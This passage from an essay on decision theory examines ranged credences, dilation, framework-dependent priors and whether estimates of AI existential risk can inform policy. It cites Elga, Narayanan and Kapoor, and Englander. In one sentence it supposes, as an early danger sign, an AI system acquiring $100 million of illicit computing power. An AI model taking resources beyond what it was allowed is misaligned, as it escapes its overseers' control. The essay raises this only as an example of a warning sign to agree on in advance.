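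She can avoid the problem by choosing between whole plans. The plan "refuse both" is worse than "take both" on every probability in her set, so she rules it out in advance, and if she refuses A, she has to take B. The drawback is that her attitude to B now depends on a past bet. Someone with the same credences who had never heard of A would be free to refuse B. This drawback seems tolerable. A government that considers precautions one at a time could easily make the mistake Elga describes, rejecting one because the risk might be low and another because the risk might be high.

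The dispute matters in practice because a wide range of probabilities can make almost any action optional. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, uses his conclusion to dismiss the worry that we know too little about the future for impartial altruism to favour any action over another. Someone who accepts ranges needs a different answer to that worry.

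### Evidence that widens the range

Evidence can also make a range wider, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the same person has a credence of exactly 1/2 that it shows heads. A truthful friend knows how the coin landed and whether H is true. The friend will say only whether "the coin landed heads" and H "match", meaning that both are true or both are false.

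If they match, the coin shows heads exactly when H is true, so her credence in heads becomes the range from 10% to 80%. If they do not match, it becomes 20% to 90%. Either way, her precise credence becomes vague, and she knows beforehand that this will happen.

This can make her want to avoid free information. Suppose she owns a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before the announcement, the ticket is worth $50 to her, so she would refuse an offer of $40. After either announcement, it is worth as little as $10 or $20 under some of her probabilities, so she will accept the $40 if she goes by the worst case. She can foresee this sale and now regards it as a mistake, so she might pay her friend to keep quiet.

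Defenders of ranges can reply that every member of the committee updates properly. A member with a credence of 10% in H moves to 10% for heads after a match and to 90% after a mismatch. The average is 50%, as the martingale property requires. Her opinion about the coin reasonably becomes vague, because the announcement ties the coin to a claim she didn't understand. The range also doesn't show that the members who raise their credence after one announcement would lower it after the other.

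This explains the widening but doesn't prevent the foreseeable sale. She could again prevent it by deciding now to refuse $40 whatever her friend says. The committee model therefore seems defensible if she makes such plans and keeps to them, which is more than precise credences require.

### Weights that depend on a framework

A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues against the single number from within Bayesian theory. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value based on the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical, even for an asteroid larger than any that people have seen strike, because routine observations provide direct evidence about its orbit. The essay claims that the probability of doom from AI is not canonical.

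The essay mainly argues that the starting weights depend on the framework. A common way to set these weights is to favour simple explanations, and the framework determines which explanations are simple to state. The essay contrasts Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about a cult that welcomes an asteroid. The models in which AI goes badly are the simple ones in a framework like Yudkowsky's, while the safer models may be the simple ones in a framework like Bostrom's. If both kinds of model predict everything we have seen so far equally well, the evidence leaves the starting weights unchanged.

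The choice of framework can change the average greatly. Suppose the dangerous models give a 50% risk and the safe ones a 1% risk. If one framework weights the dangerous models over the safe ones by 32 to 1, and another reverses that ratio, the overall probability is 48.5% under the first and 2.5% under the second. Adding more models would not narrow this gap if the framework also determines which of the new models count as simple.

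New evidence may not help either, because it can support opposite conclusions under the two frameworks. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an AI that discovers many previously unknown software flaws. Under one framework, this is a sign that capabilities are growing faster than the means to control them, while under the other it is a warning that will bring regulation in time.

A reader objected that people who argue about AI risk appeal to claims about algorithms, economics and politics, not just to their starting weights, and that ordinary evidence bears on all of these claims. The author replied that the evidence has to distinguish between the models in dispute, and that two models can match on everything up to the present but differ on what comes next.

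Both points are right, but the essay's argument holds only if the likelihood ratio between the models stays close to 1, which is a strong assumption. In the example, evidence 1,024 times as probable on the safe models as on the dangerous ones would bring the two totals to 2.5% and 1.0%. Ten heads in a row are equally strong evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. The rival camps have already made different predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the results on three AI tests were together about 17 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', if we treat the tests as independent, which they were not. But those results were about the speed of AI progress and are weak evidence of how dangerous advanced AI would be, which is where the sceptics and the concerned group differed most.

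The essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. This is true only for models in which the danger depends on some later development. If one model implies a one-third risk per century and another implies a 0.1% risk per century, surviving ten centuries is about 57 times as probable under the safer model.

Its other argument, about definitions, is that no procedure that stops after a finite time can classify every possible future correctly, because whether humanity has *permanently* lost its potential depends on the whole future. But this doesn't affect extinction by 2100, which has a deadline. Even for permanent loss, the theorem allows the errors to be very small. Each halving of the errors requires at least one extra bit of specification, so the theorem would permit a thousandfold reduction with about ten extra bits. The essay is right that those bits would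 have to come from the assessor's judgment about hard cases.

A probability that depends on the choice of framework can still be coherent. The argument shows that reasonable people may assign very different probabilities, which Savage's personal view of probability already allowed. The essay suggests that rival camps agree in advance on an early sign of danger, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates.

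### Should governments use the numbers?

Even if a person is entitled to her own probability, a government may need further justification to act on it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this argument. They think a democratic state must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to those subject to them, such as companies that want to release AI models openly. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

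Critics of a single number see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents, but there is no suitable class of past events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine records of small impacts with physics to estimate the risk from large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, which people might trust if she had a good record.

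Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could be good enough. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet their average scores would barely differ, because few questions involve such small probabilities and the penalty for each overestimate is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic penalty and about a trillion with squared error.

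This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use track records to choose between 1% and one in a million, but it does not show that the low figure is right. The critics who raise it suspect that estimates are too high, because many people become AI researchers believing that AI can change the world, and a high estimate of the risk might make someone more inclined to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who gives more weight to the people a catastrophe would kill could reasonably put the burden elsewhere.

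Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, who researches AI risk estimation, replied that the same uncertainty means the risk could be high, so the policies should hold up in that case too. He noted that Narayanan and Kapoor also say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to claim with confidence if nobody can estimate that risk. Marcus had made a related point in *p(doom)*, that a danger can kill us even if we can't estimate it well.

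Governments can often decide without an exact figure. In a comment on Marcus's essay, Englander proposed first working out the probability at which a decision would change, then checking whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of it. Take the assessor whose range runs from 0.077 to 0.195, and a precaution that halves the risk but has drawbacks as bad as a 0.03 chance of catastrophe. The precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 0.06. Her whole range is above that, so every member of her committee approves. If the drawbacks are as bad as a 0.05 chance, the threshold rises to 0.10 and the committee is divided. A government that then declines the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 0.10, whether or not it publishes a number.
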